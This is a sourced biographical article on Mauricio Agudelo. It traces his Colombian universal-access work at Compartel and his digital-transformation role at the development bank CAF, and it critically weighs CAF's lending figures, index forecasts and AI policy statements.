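# Mauricio Agudelo: career in digital policy and work at CAF

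## Education and posts before CAF

Mauricio Agudelo is an economist and telecommunications specialist who directs digital transformation at CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. CAF began in 1968 as the Corporación Andina de Fomento and kept the initials. It is based in Caracas and owned by some two dozen member states, most of them in Latin America and the Caribbean. The bank lends for public and private development projects and gives governments technical assistance, meaning expert advice and studies, with or without a loan. Digital transformation is CAF's name for its work on networks, digital government, and how firms and households use digital technology.

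Before joining CAF, Agudelo worked mostly in and around the Colombian state on universal access, the telecommunications term for bringing telephone or internet service within everyone's reach, usually with public money. *Programa Compartel de Telefonía Social 1999*, a 1999 policy paper from Colombia's Departamento Nacional de Planeación, uses the term more narrowly to mean service at an acceptable distance from home. It defines universal service as basic service in every home, so a payphone in the village square provides universal access but not universal service.

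The problem behind both is the digital divide, the gap between people or places that can use the internet and those that cannot because they lack coverage, money or skills. In *¿Cómo América Latina puede acelerar el desarrollo de la digitalización*, a set of slides for CAF, Agudelo (2018) reported that 288 million people in the region, or 46 percent, had no internet access. Urban households were about three and a half times as likely as rural ones to have a connection.

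### Education

The available information about Agudelo's education comes from short conference biographies and an author page at the bank. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has published several of these biographies. ITU's *AGUDELO Mauricio*, from April 2017, lists a degree in economics and finance and an MBA in telecommunications from the United Kingdom. The English text of ITU's *Mauricio Agudelo*, from 2019, gives the MBA as a master's degree in telecommunications. This looks like a translator's choice, since the Spanish version has "MBA".

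The other two notes also include the British MBA. CAF lists it on its author page, and the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum for regulators and the communications industry, describes Agudelo in its profile *Mauricio Agudelo* as an "economist and MBA graduate from UK". None of these notes names a university, gives a year, or identifies the country of his first degree. The 2017 note uses the word "degree" for that earlier education, while CAF's page refers to a "strong academic background" in economics and finance, which could mean a degree or something less.

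### Advisory and consulting posts

Agudelo's earliest post was probably at the National Planning Department. Only ITU's 2019 note mentions the post, at the end of a list that seems to be in reverse chronological order. The department prepares policy papers for Conpes, the government's council for economic and social policy, and has some control over agencies' spending. For example, the 1999 paper required Telecom, the state telephone company, to get the department's approval for its subsidised network plans before the money could enter Telecom's budget.

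According to the note, Agudelo advised the department "during the first stabilization program negotiated with the IMF". In such a programme, a government accepts budget and debt targets in return for loans from the International Monetary Fund. The note doesn't give the programme's year or the subject of his advice, so the job may have been in general economics and not involved telecommunications.

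Agudelo was also an adviser at the Communications Regulation Commission (CRC), Colombia's telecommunications regulator, whose work combines economics and law. In 1997 the commission proposed that a 5 percent levy on the gross revenues of long-distance operators go entirely to Telecom for the first three years and entirely to other subsidised telephony from the eleventh. Comisión de Regulación de Telecomunicaciones' *Documento Respuesta comentarios Agenda 2008* (2007) describes a new decree that gave the regulator six months to set the criteria for defining separate markets and for deciding when a company dominates one. The commission still had its older name in 2007. The notes use the newer one, but this doesn't help date Agudelo's time there, because people writing a CV tend to call a former employer by its current name.

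Agudelo also advised the Presidency of Colombia on competitiveness and innovation policy. The notes give less detail about this post than about any other. The 2017 note lists him as adviser to the President, while the 2019 note and CAF's author page name the Presidency, an office with a large staff. The International Institute of Communications profile lists him only as "advisor to Colombia". No note describes a document or decision that came out of the work.

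Agudelo was also a consultant to two foreign organizations, the Inter-American Development Bank and USAID, which was the United States government's foreign aid agency. The bank, based in Washington, lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean and, like CAF, provides technical assistance. The notes don't include the subjects of this consulting work. Agudelo's last job before CAF seems to have been at an international strategy consulting firm, whose name does not appear in the notes.

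### Compartel

More can be said about Agudelo's post at Compartel than about his others, because the programme itself is documented. Until 1994 Colombia funded telephones in poor and remote places through cross-subsidies between local and long-distance service, which Telecom used to reach parts of more than 500 municipalities. Law 142 of 1994 abolished the cross-subsidies and made the Communications Fund, a public fund attached to the Ministry of Communications, responsible for funding these telephones.

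The Fund performed badly at first. A 1997 plan set a target of 975,239 new lines by 2000, but by the end of 1998 the Fund had contracted for less than 8 percent of them. The Departamento Nacional de Planeación found that the plan had overestimated the Fund's income and confused universal access with universal service. Officials had also chosen the locations together with the operators, without a clear rule for prioritizing them, and had signed contracts without competition.

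Compartel corrected the earlier approach by providing shared telephone lines instead of home lines. Escobar Sarria, Paz Martínez and Ospina Saavedra (2009), in *Colombia*, a study for the Association for Progressive Communications, date the programme's creation to December 1998, while *Estudios previos*, by the ICT ministry (MinTIC), traces it to the policy paper of 1999. At the end of 1997, the ministry had counted 10,212 localities, of which 5,709 had no telephone service, and 4,518 of those were scattered rural settlements. The programme gave priority to villages of twenty or more adjoining houses, then to the larger scattered settlements, with preference for those that had a school or a health post.

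The government awarded the subsidy by tender, choosing the localities and inviting companies to compete for the right to serve them. A winning company received public money towards its business plan, installed the telephones and owned the equipment. It had to start service within eighteen months and keep it running for ten years, with a cap on call prices and periodic inspections. It could also sell other services in the area, without subsidy. The subsidy was meant to cover enough of the cost to make it worthwhile to serve villages too poor to attract an operator. The first budget was 142,764 million pesos.

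According to the Ministerio de Comunicaciones' *Programa Compartel de Telecomunicaciones Sociales* (2004), 9,745 rural localities had a Compartel telephone by November 2004, nearly 7,800 of them over a satellite link. This cost US$51 million, or a little over $5,200 per locality. Another $102 million paid for 1,440 telecentres (public rooms with computers and telephones) and for broadband in 3,000 schools and 774 town halls, hospitals and military posts. Subsidies now ran for six years in some contracts and ten in others. The ministry's measure of telephone coverage had risen from 37 percent in 1999 to 83 percent, though some 4,000 rural localities still had no community telephone.

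Those figures are for what the programme installed, not all of which was working on a given day. Between 10 and 14 percent of the 670 telecentres from the first phase were closed in the months the Ministerio de Comunicaciones measured in 2004. In October of that year, a third of the 1,134 faulty telephone lines had taken more than thirty days to repair. The telephones ran on prepaid cards, which were often hard to find nearby. Users were least happy with this means of payment and scored it 48 out of 100. The ministry attributed much of the downtime to power cuts and to local managers who did not keep to their opening hours.

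Escobar Sarria and colleagues complain instead that in its early years the programme did not necessarily consult communities about what the equipment was for. An outreach effort followed in 2001 and 2002. A later Universidad de los Andes study of 922 telecentres found that a centre needed both machines and a manager trained to help the public. In 2007, with 1,490 telecentres in place, the government rewrote Compartel's brief to give more weight to use. The civil-society report GISWatch still counted the telecentres' survival among the programme's major challenges.

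How much of this was Agudelo's work depends on when he ran the programme, and only one date is available. ITU held a workshop in Mexico City on 16–19 November 2004 to agree on ways of counting public internet access. *Global indicators workshop on community access to ICTs* (ITU, 2004) explains that most households in developing countries had no computer or internet connection, so a count of telephone lines missed much of the digital divide. ITU's agenda lists "M. Agudelo Pérez, COMPARTEL" among the speakers on measurement, and its list of documents credits "Agudelo Pérez, Compartel" with number 64, the ministry slides with the closures and repair times. Much of the set describes how Compartel monitored its contractors through daily checks on each telecentre's traffic and outside supervisors who made monthly telephone surveys and field visits.

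The 2004 papers are the best outside evidence that Agudelo worked at Compartel, but they do not give his job title. The organisation chart in the slides shows a "Gerente", or manager, at the head of the programme. The later notes use "Director", and the International Institute of Communications profile uses "National Director of Universal Access to ICT in Colombia". These are probably three names for the same job, but the 2004 papers do not show that Agudelo held it.

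It is also not certain that these records all refer to the same Agudelo. The file name of his 2018 slides, on the website of the United Nations' Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean, gives his full name as Eduardo Mauricio Agudelo, and the contact address on the last page begins with an "e". So he goes by his middle name, which fits the "M." on the agenda, and his first name helps to rule out other people called Mauricio Agudelo. The second surname, Pérez, appears in none of the notes from the CAF years, but a namesake at the same small programme would be quite a coincidence.

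### How far the notes agree

| Note | Experience | Role at the consulting firm | Posts left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU, April 2017 | 20+ years | consultant partner | National Planning, Inter-American Development Bank, USAID |
| ITU, 2019 | over 19 years | associate consultant | none |
| CAF author page, marked December 2025 | over 15 years | associate consultant | National Planning |
| International Institute of Communications, undated | over 20 years | not mentioned | National Planning, consulting firm (Presidency and CRC not named, only advice to Colombia) |

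According to all four notes, Agudelo was in charge of universal access in Colombia, advised the government on competitiveness and innovation, and has a British MBA. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Agudelo or someone at the bank probably wrote each note. CAF's page and the 2019 note also share whole phrases, including "market reforms" and "equity and debt transactions" in the same order, so one is almost certainly an edited copy of the other.

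The two notes suggest different start dates for Agudelo's career. More than 20 years of experience in 2017 puts the start in 1997 or earlier, while "over 19" in 2019 suggests about 2000. Both figures could be true, since someone with 22 years' experience also has over 19, but a writer would not normally round that way. The difference may arise because the 2017 figure covers technology, media, telecommunications and corporate strategy, while the 2019 figure leaves out corporate strategy.

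CAF's figure of "over 15" years must come from text much older than the page's update stamp of 3 December 2025. Counting back 15 years from that date would put the start of his career in about 2010, well after the Mexico City workshop. If someone wrote the text around 2015, it matches the 2019 note almost exactly, and both imply a start in about 2000.

The disagreement over whether Agudelo was a partner or an associate at the consulting firm matters more, because partners usually own a share of the business and associates usually work for them. The Spanish note uses "consultor asociado", which a hurried translator could turn into either. Three notes, including the Spanish one, support "associate", but they share a text and so count as one source.

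There are no start or end dates in the notes for any of Agudelo's posts before CAF. The order of the lists suggests a sequence (National Planning, then the two foreign clients, the regulator, Compartel, the Presidency and the consulting firm), but none of the lists is labelled as chronological, and consulting for a development bank can easily overlap with other work. The only fixed date is November 2004, which could fall at the beginning of his time at Compartel or near the end.

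## Posts and projects at CAF

### Job titles

Agudelo was working at CAF by November 2015. CAF's *Opportunities to accelerate the development of a regional digital ecosystem* (2015), a news item about an industry forum, quotes him as an "ICT and Telecommunications specialist". He was a "senior specialist" by April 2017, according to CAF's *What it Takes to Expand Broadband in Latin America* (2017). A December 2020 article on his talk at eLAC, a regional conference on digital policy, gives his title as digital agenda coordinator (CAF, 2020). By April 2025 he was director of digital transformation, according to CAF's *AI, a tool for transformation* (2025).

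The International Institute of Communications profile gives a much earlier date, describing Agudelo as head of the Digital Transformation Directorate "since 2016". This conflicts with ITU's April 2017 description of him as a senior specialist, although he was already "leading the bank's digital transformation strategy". In ITU's 2019 note he was still a specialist, but led a programme for the digital transformation of Latin America. He probably took charge of the work in 2016, before he became head of the directorate, and the profile probably applies his later title to the whole period.

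CAF's website does not reliably show which title Agudelo held at a given date. *Building a digital miracle for all* (Agudelo, 2019) lists him as "Director de Transformación Digital" in the byline but as coordinator of the Digital Agenda in the note at the foot of the page, probably because the site shows authors' current titles even on old articles. CAF's author page, however, was out of date in December 2025, when it still listed him as a "telecommunications expert" in charge of broadband strategy.

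The author page also lists him in the Vice-Presidency for Infrastructure, and this part seems roughly current. CAF's general manager for infrastructure is responsible for digital transformation projects as well as transport and energy, according to the United Nations' December 2025 biography *Ángel Cárdenas Sosa*.

### Loans, equity and advice

CAF funds digital work through loans to governments and companies, equity stakes in companies, and technical assistance.

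Nearly all of CAF's money for digital work goes into loans. *Connectivity, inclusion, and digital transformation for greater progress* (Italia, 2024), the bank's impact report on this work, lists US$2.79 billion for 16 countries between 2019 and 2024. Of this, $2.77 billion went into 41 loans, an average of about $68 million each. Another $17 million, less than 1 percent of the total, went into 85 technical assistance operations, or about $200,000 each. CAF's Spanish summary of the report also lists nine equity investments in regional projects.

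Digital government was the most common purpose, included in 33 of the 41 loans, while connectivity was included in 13 and the digitalization of businesses in 8. These figures add up to more than 41 because some loans have several purposes. For example, a $120 million loan to Trinidad and Tobago supports a cybersecurity strategy, digital identification and cloud computing for the public sector. In the Argentine province of Santa Fe, CAF supported a programme to add 3,400 kilometres of optical fibre, which is also meant to build schools and train teachers. With non-digital parts like these included, the 41 loans total nearly $4.74 billion.

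The technical assistance is closer to what Agudelo presented in public. In 2017 he gave a talk in Manizales, Colombia, about a study by CAF, the consultancy Deloitte and cet.la, a telecommunications research centre. They looked for the obstacles that cities put in the way of new antennas and networks, then built an index of how ready each city was. According to an estimate in an earlier study, Colombia, Mexico and Peru needed about 72,000 new antennas in five years and $24.3 billion of investment. That investment is almost nine times what CAF spent on digital work in all 16 countries between 2019 and 2024. CAF is too small to pay for the networks itself, so it makes sense for it to spend a little on removing the obstacles for companies that can.

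By 2020 he was presenting similar work for agriculture. CAF and Deloitte had devised a method for choosing which supply chains to digitalize first and drawing up a plan for each. They tried it on the farms and exporters of Ica, in Peru. Their plan had six objectives and 31 initiatives, including training, trials of 5G and finance for firms that adopt digital tools. Sensors would track soil moisture and temperature to help growers decide when to irrigate and harvest, and better data on stocks and delivery times would reduce losses on the way to port. CAF expected to use the method again with two groups of producers in Ecuador. The 2020 article describes the plan at an early stage and includes no results from Ica.

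### Internet para Todos

Internet para Todos ("Internet for All"), a company that provides 4G mobile internet in rural Peru, is an example of CAF's use of equity. The bank invested $15.5 million in 2018. Its partners were Telefónica, the Spanish telephone company, Facebook (now Meta), and IDB Invest, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank. Méndez-Romero, in *Brechas y Esperanzas*, dates the company to 2019, so CAF probably committed its money before the partners had formally set it up. The $2.79 billion excludes this investment because it counts only from 2019.

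Compartel was also meant for villages that operators ignored, but it paid contractors a subsidy. In Peru, CAF owns part of the company and can lose its money if the company fails.

In July 2019 Agudelo wrote that the company aimed to connect more than 6 million people in more than 30,000 rural places. He gave no deadline. He also hoped to extend the programme to the rest of Latin America "in the medium term".

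After five years the company had reached 3.7 million people in 20,000 places, according to Italia. Méndez-Romero, dean of engineering at the Universidad del Rosario in Bogotá, gives the same number of people but just over 18,000 places. These figures are about 62 percent of the target for people and 60 to 67 percent of the target for places. The two accounts are not independent of each other or of the company. Méndez-Romero was writing up an October 2024 conference at which the company's chief executive, Teresa Gomes, gave the figures. The organizers included CAF, Telefónica and Internet para Todos. Both accounts are about Peru, and neither shows any sign of the wider expansion that Agudelo had hoped for.

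It also isn't clear what counts as reaching someone. Italia writes that people "benefited" and Méndez-Romero that the company had "connected" them, and either word could cover everyone living within range of an antenna. This could make a large difference, since according to figures from the same conference, only 45 million of the 225 million Latin Americans without mobile internet lived outside the coverage area. The rest had a signal but did not use it because of the cost or a lack of skills.

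### What the impact report measures

In the report's main result, Italia estimates that better internet access will create 116,000 jobs in the countries CAF supports. Italia calculated this for three projects worth $489 million, combining effects that other researchers had found elsewhere with official statistics on employment and poverty. Italia did not evaluate Internet para Todos, or any other CAF digital project, by comparing people who got the service with similar people who did not.

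In the most relevant of those studies, Galperin and colleagues (2022) found that internet access in rural Ecuador raised employment by 3 to 5 percent and income from work by 15 to 22 percent. The report's summary gives a wider range for employment, 3 to 13 percent, because it includes Hjort and Poulsen's (2019) results from Africa. Whether CAF's borrowers will see the same effects depends on how much they resemble those places, and nobody has checked the estimates against what happened after the loans. The estimate for government services has the same weakness. For a single $75 million project, Italia uses a figure from Chong and colleagues (2022) and expects digital procedures to cut the time needed to get an identity document by 40 percent.

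The report's notes label the figures as the authors' estimates. They also acknowledge that some studies found no significant effect of internet access on firms' productivity, and that it is hard to prove that the internet causes economic growth.

Agudelo was one of 14 people Italia thanked for comments, and the report's references include three of his works, but the report came from CAF's impact evaluation department, not his directorate. The oldest of the three works, from 2014, is in CAF's online library, so he may have been writing for the bank a year before the first dated mention of his job there.

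### The claim of US$5 billion

According to his International Institute of Communications profile, Agudelo has "mobilized over USD 5 billion in financing" for regional projects. His colleague Eduardo Chomali, who leads CAF's digital transformation projects, "contributed to a portfolio of more than USD 5 billion" in connectivity, digital government, cybersecurity and related fields, according to New Energy Events' conference biography *Eduardo Chomali*. The two figures almost certainly refer to the same money. "Contributed to" better describes any one employee's role, since a large loan needs a team to design it, the bank's approval, and a government willing to borrow.

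The figure is plausible for the bank as a whole if it includes the full value of every project with a digital part. Counted that way, the 2019–2024 operations come to $4.74 billion, and loans from before or after those years could easily take the total past $5 billion. If only the digital parts count, the total for those operations is just $2.79 billion. The word "mobilized" is also ambiguous, since development banks often use it for money that their lending attracts from others. Italia uses it this way for a much smaller sum, the $11.4 million that third parties gave for feasibility studies and digital infrastructure.

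The profile also calls Agudelo the "architect" of a regional Digital Transformation Facility, whose subjects include connectivity and new technologies. In development banking, a facility is usually a pool of money set aside for one purpose, with its own rules. The profile doesn't give the facility's size, starting date or funders, and the impact report doesn't mention it. It could be a working fund, or a proposal that still needed funding at the time of the profile.

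### How AI reached the directorate

CAF's work on AI seems to have started outside Agudelo's team. In September 2021, at the launch of a study on AI in the public sector, the bank's executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, said the bank had created a State Digital Innovation Directorate in 2019 to help governments use data and new technology (CAF, 2021). Carlos Santiso headed the directorate, according to the World Economic Forum's *Carlos Santiso*, which calls it the Digital Innovation in Government Directorate. That biography places Santiso in Bogotá from September 2018, which may be when he joined the bank rather than when the directorate opened.

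CAF also began helping the Colombian government with AI policy in 2019. The main product was an ethical framework for public-sector AI projects. In December 2021 CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and the World Bank supported a mission of foreign experts, led by Sandra Cortesi of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to plan how Colombia would put its policy into practice. CAF (2021) did not name the unit responsible when it announced the mission, but the subject matches Santiso's directorate much better than Agudelo's; a year earlier Agudelo had been talking about farm sensors and supply chains.

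In 2022, CAF went on to form an alliance with UNESCO on the ethics of AI and AI governance, meaning the institutions, policies and rules a country uses to direct and limit the use of AI. By April 2025, the two organizations had worked in seven countries, which CAF's article does not name. They helped governments write AI policies, trained people, and set up what the article calls "normative experimentation models". These are probably regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under relaxed rules while officials watch.

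The alliance also supported regional meetings of ministers in Santiago in October 2023 and in Montevideo a year later. The ministers approved a roadmap covering regulation, vulnerable groups, the environment, jobs and computing power. In Montevideo, CAF and UNESCO renewed their agreement and promised to support UNESCO's readiness assessment, which measures how prepared a country is for AI. The impact report lists nearly 30 CAF initiatives on AI, ranging from advice on regulation to AI laboratories. It gives no combined budget or results for them.

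The digital transformation team was working on AI by August 2024, when Enrique Zapata, a senior executive in the team, spoke for the bank about AI at a round table of ministers in Cartagena (CAF, 2024). By April 2025, CAF was interviewing Agudelo about what governments and companies should do about AI. His International Institute of Communications profile lists "applied artificial intelligence" and "digital State innovation" as parts of his agenda, and the second closely resembles the name of Santiso's old directorate. Agudelo's team probably took over at least part of that directorate's work between late 2021 and the summer of 2024. The exact date is unknown, as is whether the older directorate closed.

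### Changes in 2026

In March 2026 CAF appointed Julissa Cruz Abreu as director of sustainable digital infrastructure. She had led Indotel, the Dominican telecommunications regulator, since 2020. Her job covers data centres, computing capacity and their energy supply, according to DR1's *Julissa Cruz Abreu appointed CAF Director of Sustainable Digital Infrastructure* (2026). The role overlaps with Agudelo's work on connectivity, but her title differs from his and DR1 does not describe her as his replacement. She may run a new unit alongside his or one that was once part of it.

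Six months later, at a forum in Santiago, CAF announced that it would double its finance for digital transformation over the next five years, to more than $12 billion. Diario Libre's *CAF destinará 12,000 millones de dólares a la transformación digital en Latinoamérica* (2026), a report from the news agency EFE, describes this as an investment in digital projects, but the fuller account in News Millenium's *CAF convoca a América Latina y el Caribe a definir su papel* (2026) refers to projects with "significant components" of digital transformation. Doubling to $12 billion implies about $6 billion over the previous five years, more than twice what Italia counted over six. Either lending rose very quickly after 2024 or, more likely, the new figure includes the full cost of projects that are only partly digital. It is also separate from the "more than USD 12 billion" in Cárdenas Sosa's biography,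 which is the value of his whole infrastructure portfolio, including roads and power.

The plan runs to 2031. CAF intends to help governments use AI safely, to finance networks, data centres and cybersecurity, and to help smaller firms adopt AI. It also hopes to attract more money from private companies and other lenders.

Agudelo probably still runs the digital transformation directorate, but the 2026 reports don't confirm it. DR1 and News Millenium don't mention him, but their accounts are mostly about Cruz Abreu and visiting ministers, so the omission is little evidence that he has left. The Five Islands AI Conference page that lists him as director and his International Institute of Communications profile are both undated. CAF's programme for a January 2026 forum lists another official, Corina Arroyo, as corporate manager for digital transformation and operations. Her session was about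 how the bank handles its own data, which is a different job from lending to governments.

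## Public statements, from broadband to artificial intelligence

From 2017 to 2025, Agudelo spoke mostly about attracting more investment to Latin America's networks and getting firms and households to use them better. He came to AI late, and his advice on it closely resembles his earlier advice on broadband. Most of the evidence is slides, short articles and interviews from CAF or its partners, and the slides leave out whatever he explained aloud.

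### Broadband and productivity

The study Agudelo presented in Manizales in April 2017 was about the local rules that slow network construction. Of the 72,000 new antennas in the earlier estimate, Mexico needed 40,000, Colombia 19,000 and Peru 13,000. The $24.3 billion cost is nearly $340,000 per antenna, so it probably includes other network equipment. According to CAF, many of the obstacles appear only after a government has adopted a broadband plan and starts planning projects. CAF's news item doesn't quote Agudelo directly.

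A year later, in his talk at the UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), Agudelo argued that the region needed higher productivity and that digitalization could provide it. He mainly cited multifactor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Between 2003 and 2016 it contributed −0.48 percent to growth in Latin America, compared with 3.52 percent in China and 1.76 percent in India.

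He used the CAF digital ecosystem index to connect this with digitalization. The index scores countries and regions from 0 to 100 on how far they have digitalized. The 2018 version combined 64 indicators in eight groups, including network coverage, prices, competition and firms' use of technology. Each group seems to have had a weight of 10 or 15 percent.

Productivity had grown faster where the index had grown faster. The fitted curve accounted for 59 percent of the variation in labour productivity growth, but only 27 percent of the variation in multifactor productivity growth, the measure in his main figure. This is weak evidence that digitalization raises productivity, since fast-growing economies can afford more phones and networks. The index also included a country's level of economic development, so it would tend to rise with productivity whether or not digital technology had any effect.

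Agudelo also argued that infrastructure was only part of the problem. Latin America scored 72 for the digital infrastructure of firms, against 94 for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It scored 37 against 55 for the use of digital technology in processing, a larger gap in relative terms.

### Investment and universal access funds

The 2018 slides give three estimates of how far the region lagged behind the OECD in telecommunications investment per person. The headline figure was 57 percent less. Another slide compares $463 with $852 over five years, or 46 percent less, and a third compares $42.83 with $140.88 for 2016 alone, or 70 percent less. The slides don't explain the differences, which may come from the years or types of investment included.

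In his July 2019 article, Agudelo wrote that OECD countries invest 57 percent more per person than Latin America. This gap is much smaller than the one in the 2018 headline. If Latin America invests 57 percent less than the OECD, then the OECD invests about 133 percent more. The comparison was probably reversed without recalculating the percentage, though the mistake could have come from the English translation.

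He blamed the shortfall partly on poor incentives for investors and on policies designed for an earlier period. About 280 million people still had no internet access, because they had no coverage or could not afford the service. He wanted governments to rethink their universal access funds and find new ways to attract investment to remote areas. He cited Internet para Todos, in which CAF had invested, as an example.

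The article lists several technologies that could help industries become more productive, including cloud computing, big data and connected devices, but not AI.

### The pandemic and after

*Las Oportunidades de la Digitalización en América Latina frente al COVID-19* (Agudelo, Chomali and colleagues, 2020), published by CAF and ECLAC, examines how well the region's networks had prepared it for the pandemic. Its subjects include remote work, education and health care. In the abstract, which contains no figures, they call telecommunications infrastructure critical to economic and social life and promise a review of what governments had done. Agudelo is the first of twelve authors, who are not listed alphabetically, but the order doesn't show which parts he wrote.

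*Digitalización inclusiva para la reactivación sustentable* (2022) is a set of slides for an April 2022 talk, available on the website of the UN trade and development body UNCTAD. The slides name CAF but no speaker, so they are better evidence of the bank's position than of Agudelo's own words. They put the region 21 to 23 points behind the OECD on the index throughout 2004–2021 and list seven priorities, including affordable access, more investment, research, and the digitalization of small firms. AI appears only under skills, where the slides call for more researchers and software developers in AI and virtual reality.

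Agudelo discussed how to finance networks in more detail in an interview for *Las redes de telecomunicaciones son la base para una transformación digital* (2023), a magazine issue published by ASIET, the region's telecommunications trade association. He mainly argued that networks have to be financially sustainable over the medium and long term. This is harder in Latin America because returns are lower than in rich countries, the terrain is often difficult, and many people without a connection live in remote places. He recommended stable regulation, tax incentives, and partnerships in which governments and companies share the risks.

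He also explained how CAF avoids paying for networks that the market would build anyway. Before financing a project, it uses a feasibility study to assess where people live, what services they already have and at what prices, and how much demand is unmet. Internet para Todos needed a change in the rules as well as money, because it could operate only once Peru allowed specialised rural operators.

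Agudelo returned to local barriers, the subject of the 2017 study. CAF had sorted the obstacles in Colombia, Mexico and Peru into procedures, environmental conditions, health and technology. He thought the lack of uniform rules was one of the worst obstacles. Mexico has more than 2,400 municipalities, and each could in principle set its own rules. One remedy, already law in Colombia, Peru and several other countries, is to approve a permit automatically if the authority misses its deadline.

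This would help the companies that publish the magazine. Agudelo did not discuss which environmental or health rules might be worth the delay. He also did not mention AI, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT six months earlier.

### The digital ecosystem index in the 2024 talk

In September 2024 Agudelo spoke in Cartagena at an international workshop run by the CRC, the Colombian regulator he had once advised. CRC (2024) lists him in the agenda as introducing a panel on digital markets, so this talk has confirmation from outside CAF. In the slides, Agudelo (2024), in *La transformación digital en América*, used the index to argue that Latin America and the Caribbean was falling behind:

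| Year | Region's score | "Advanced" threshold | Points short | World population below the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 26 | 40 | 14 | 71% |
| 2010 | 31.5 | 45 | 13.5 | 73% |
| 2023 | 47 | 55 | 8 | 73% |
| 2045 (forecast) | "intermediate/low" | "very advanced" | not given | 13% |

These scores are not directly comparable with the ones from 2018, because CAF had since rebuilt the index around seven groups, adding one for the environment and one for digital government. In the older version, the region scored about 22 for 2004 and 45 for 2015. Combining the two versions would make digitalization appear to have almost stopped after 2015.

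In the 2022 slides, a country counted as advanced in 2021 if it scored above 48, but in the 2024 talk the threshold for 2023 was 55. The 2022 bands may have been meant only for comparing countries within the region. Neither set of slides explains how CAF chose the cut-offs.

The region has been catching up, according to the talk's own figures. Its distance from the "advanced" threshold fell from 14 points to 8, almost entirely after 2010. If the region and the threshold both kept moving at their 2010–2023 pace, the region would become "advanced" in about 2042. Its gap with the OECD is less encouraging, having stayed at 21 to 23 points, but the region is still closer in relative terms because both scores have risen.

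Agudelo's forecast is much gloomier, with the region ahead of only 13 percent of the world's population in 20 years unless it digitalizes faster. This could happen even as the region's own score rises, because that percentage depends on how many people live in the countries that overtake it, so a few very large countries can change the result.

The slides give no method. The order of countries on the 2045 chart, which seems to run from the lowest score to the highest, suggests that the projection simply extends each country's recent growth. Vietnam, which was behind Latin America in 2023, ends up ahead of Switzerland, and Armenia passes the Netherlands. Such a projection is unreliable over two decades because a country that starts low can grow quickly by adding basic connections, but its growth usually slows once most people have them. Scores also can't rise above 100, the top of the scale.

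The 13 percent is also hard to reconcile with the chart, because India, which has more than a sixth of the world's people, appears just below the region in 2045. The 73 percent for 2023 may have a similar problem. China was below the region in 2010 and above it in 2023, which should have cut the share sharply, yet the share did not change. The charts or the percentages could be wrong, so the forecast is better read as a warning than as an estimate.

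### AI in the 2024 talk

AI was a small part of the talk. One slide lists the region's strengths and gaps under four headings: vision, infrastructure, talent, and research and innovation. The last discussion question was whether Latin America had the right conditions for developing AI. Another slide, on the growth of regulation, covers privacy, cybersecurity, competition and content moderation, but does not mention AI.

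Agudelo's talk at the workshop was mainly about whether the region could build and use AI. A separate keynote on ethics, disinformation and human rights in digital services covered the technology's risks.

### The April 2025 article

Agudelo's most detailed public statements on AI are in a 21 April 2025 article on CAF's website. Part of it is an interview with him, and the rest is CAF's own text with two quotations from him.

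When asked what governments should do to adopt AI, Agudelo said, "First, define a governance structure", and then a public policy or digital agenda. He didn't describe the structure, which could be a ministry, a new agency or a committee. This order makes sense because a policy achieves little if nobody has the authority to carry it out. Colombia, for example, already had an AI policy in 2021 when it brought in foreign experts to plan how to put it into practice. But a government also needs some idea of its policy before it can decide what powers the structure should have.

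He then named four areas of work:

- computing infrastructure, and also broadband
- research and development in universities and the digital industry
- training people to work in AI
- the use of AI by companies in their business models

The first three match headings on the 2024 slide. The fourth is close to his 2018 argument that firms had networks but used them too little in production. Broadband is still on the list because people without a connection can't use most AI services.

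He advised companies to make AI adoption a matter for boards and senior managers instead of chief technology officers, and to invest in AI start-ups. A board can change a company's business model, which a technology department usually can't do alone. He gave no examples of companies that had done this, or figures for what they had gained.

The article also covers language models and energy use, but doesn't quote Agudelo on either. CAF writes that many language models are in English and include too little Spanish, which limits the region's digital industry. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group figure that compares the electricity use of four large AI companies with one hour of Colombia's. The comparison means little as it stands because it gives no period for the companies' use. CAF also lists Brazil, Uruguay, Chile and Colombia as countries designing modern AI policies, and says that 30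 percent of the region's people still have no internet access.

### The claim about job losses

In his strongest statement on AI's risks, Agudelo said that demand for coding and related skills was growing, and that where many people failed to acquire them, "there will be significant job losses". He gave no number, date or country, which makes the claim hard to test.

The argument is also missing a step. More demand for programmers creates jobs, some of which employers may be unable to fill. Other people lose their jobs only if AI takes over their current work, or if their employers lose business to companies that use AI better. Agudelo may have had this in mind, but the quotation doesn't include it. Generative AI can also write code, so demand for programming skills may not keep growing.

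ECLAC's *Overcoming Development Traps in Latin America and the Caribbean* (2025) examines the workforce affected by AI in seven Latin American countries by education and age, treating machine learning and generative AI separately. The separation helps in judging Agudelo's claim, because a system that drafts documents may affect office workers with degrees more than manual workers with little schooling. A lack of digital skills would then be a poor guide to whose job was at risk.

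A worker affected by AI may lose the job, keep it with different tasks, or get more done in it, so the number of affected workers is not enough to confirm a forecast of large job losses. ECLAC shares Agudelo's broader concern that digital technology could widen existing inequalities unless governments plan for it. It treats skills and internet access as central to the problem, which supports his case for training but not his prediction about jobs.

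ECLAC's study is also not fully independent of Agudelo's earlier work. Fernando Rojas, who helped draft it, co-wrote the 2020 pandemic study, as did three of the people who provided input: Raúl Katz, Fernando Callorda and Juan Jung.

### Conferences and later statements

Agudelo's latest dated statement is the April 2025 article. He also has a speaker page for the Five Islands AI Conference, which a campus of the University of the West Indies holds in Antigua. The page describes his career but gives no date, talk title or opinion about AI. Enrique Zapata, CAF's AI coordinator, presented the bank's plan for national AI programmes at the June 2025 conference, according to The UWI's *CAF Presents Roadmap for National AI Implementation at UWI Five Islands Conference* (2025). Agudelo may have spoken in another session or another year.

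His profile at the International Institute of Communications (IIC) describes him as "advocating for using AI to tackle structural challenges" and as co-author of "key publications on AI", but doesn't name the publications or the event for which he supplied the profile. The institute held two conferences in the region in 2025 with AI on the agenda. The first, in Panama City in May, included a session on how governments were overseeing AI, according to IIC's *Annual Latin America & Caribbean Digital Communications and Media Forum* (2025). The second, in Bogotá in October, included AI's effects on connectivity, creativity and trust among its subjects, according to IIC's *Annual Conference 2025* (2025). The profile alone doesn't show that he attended either.

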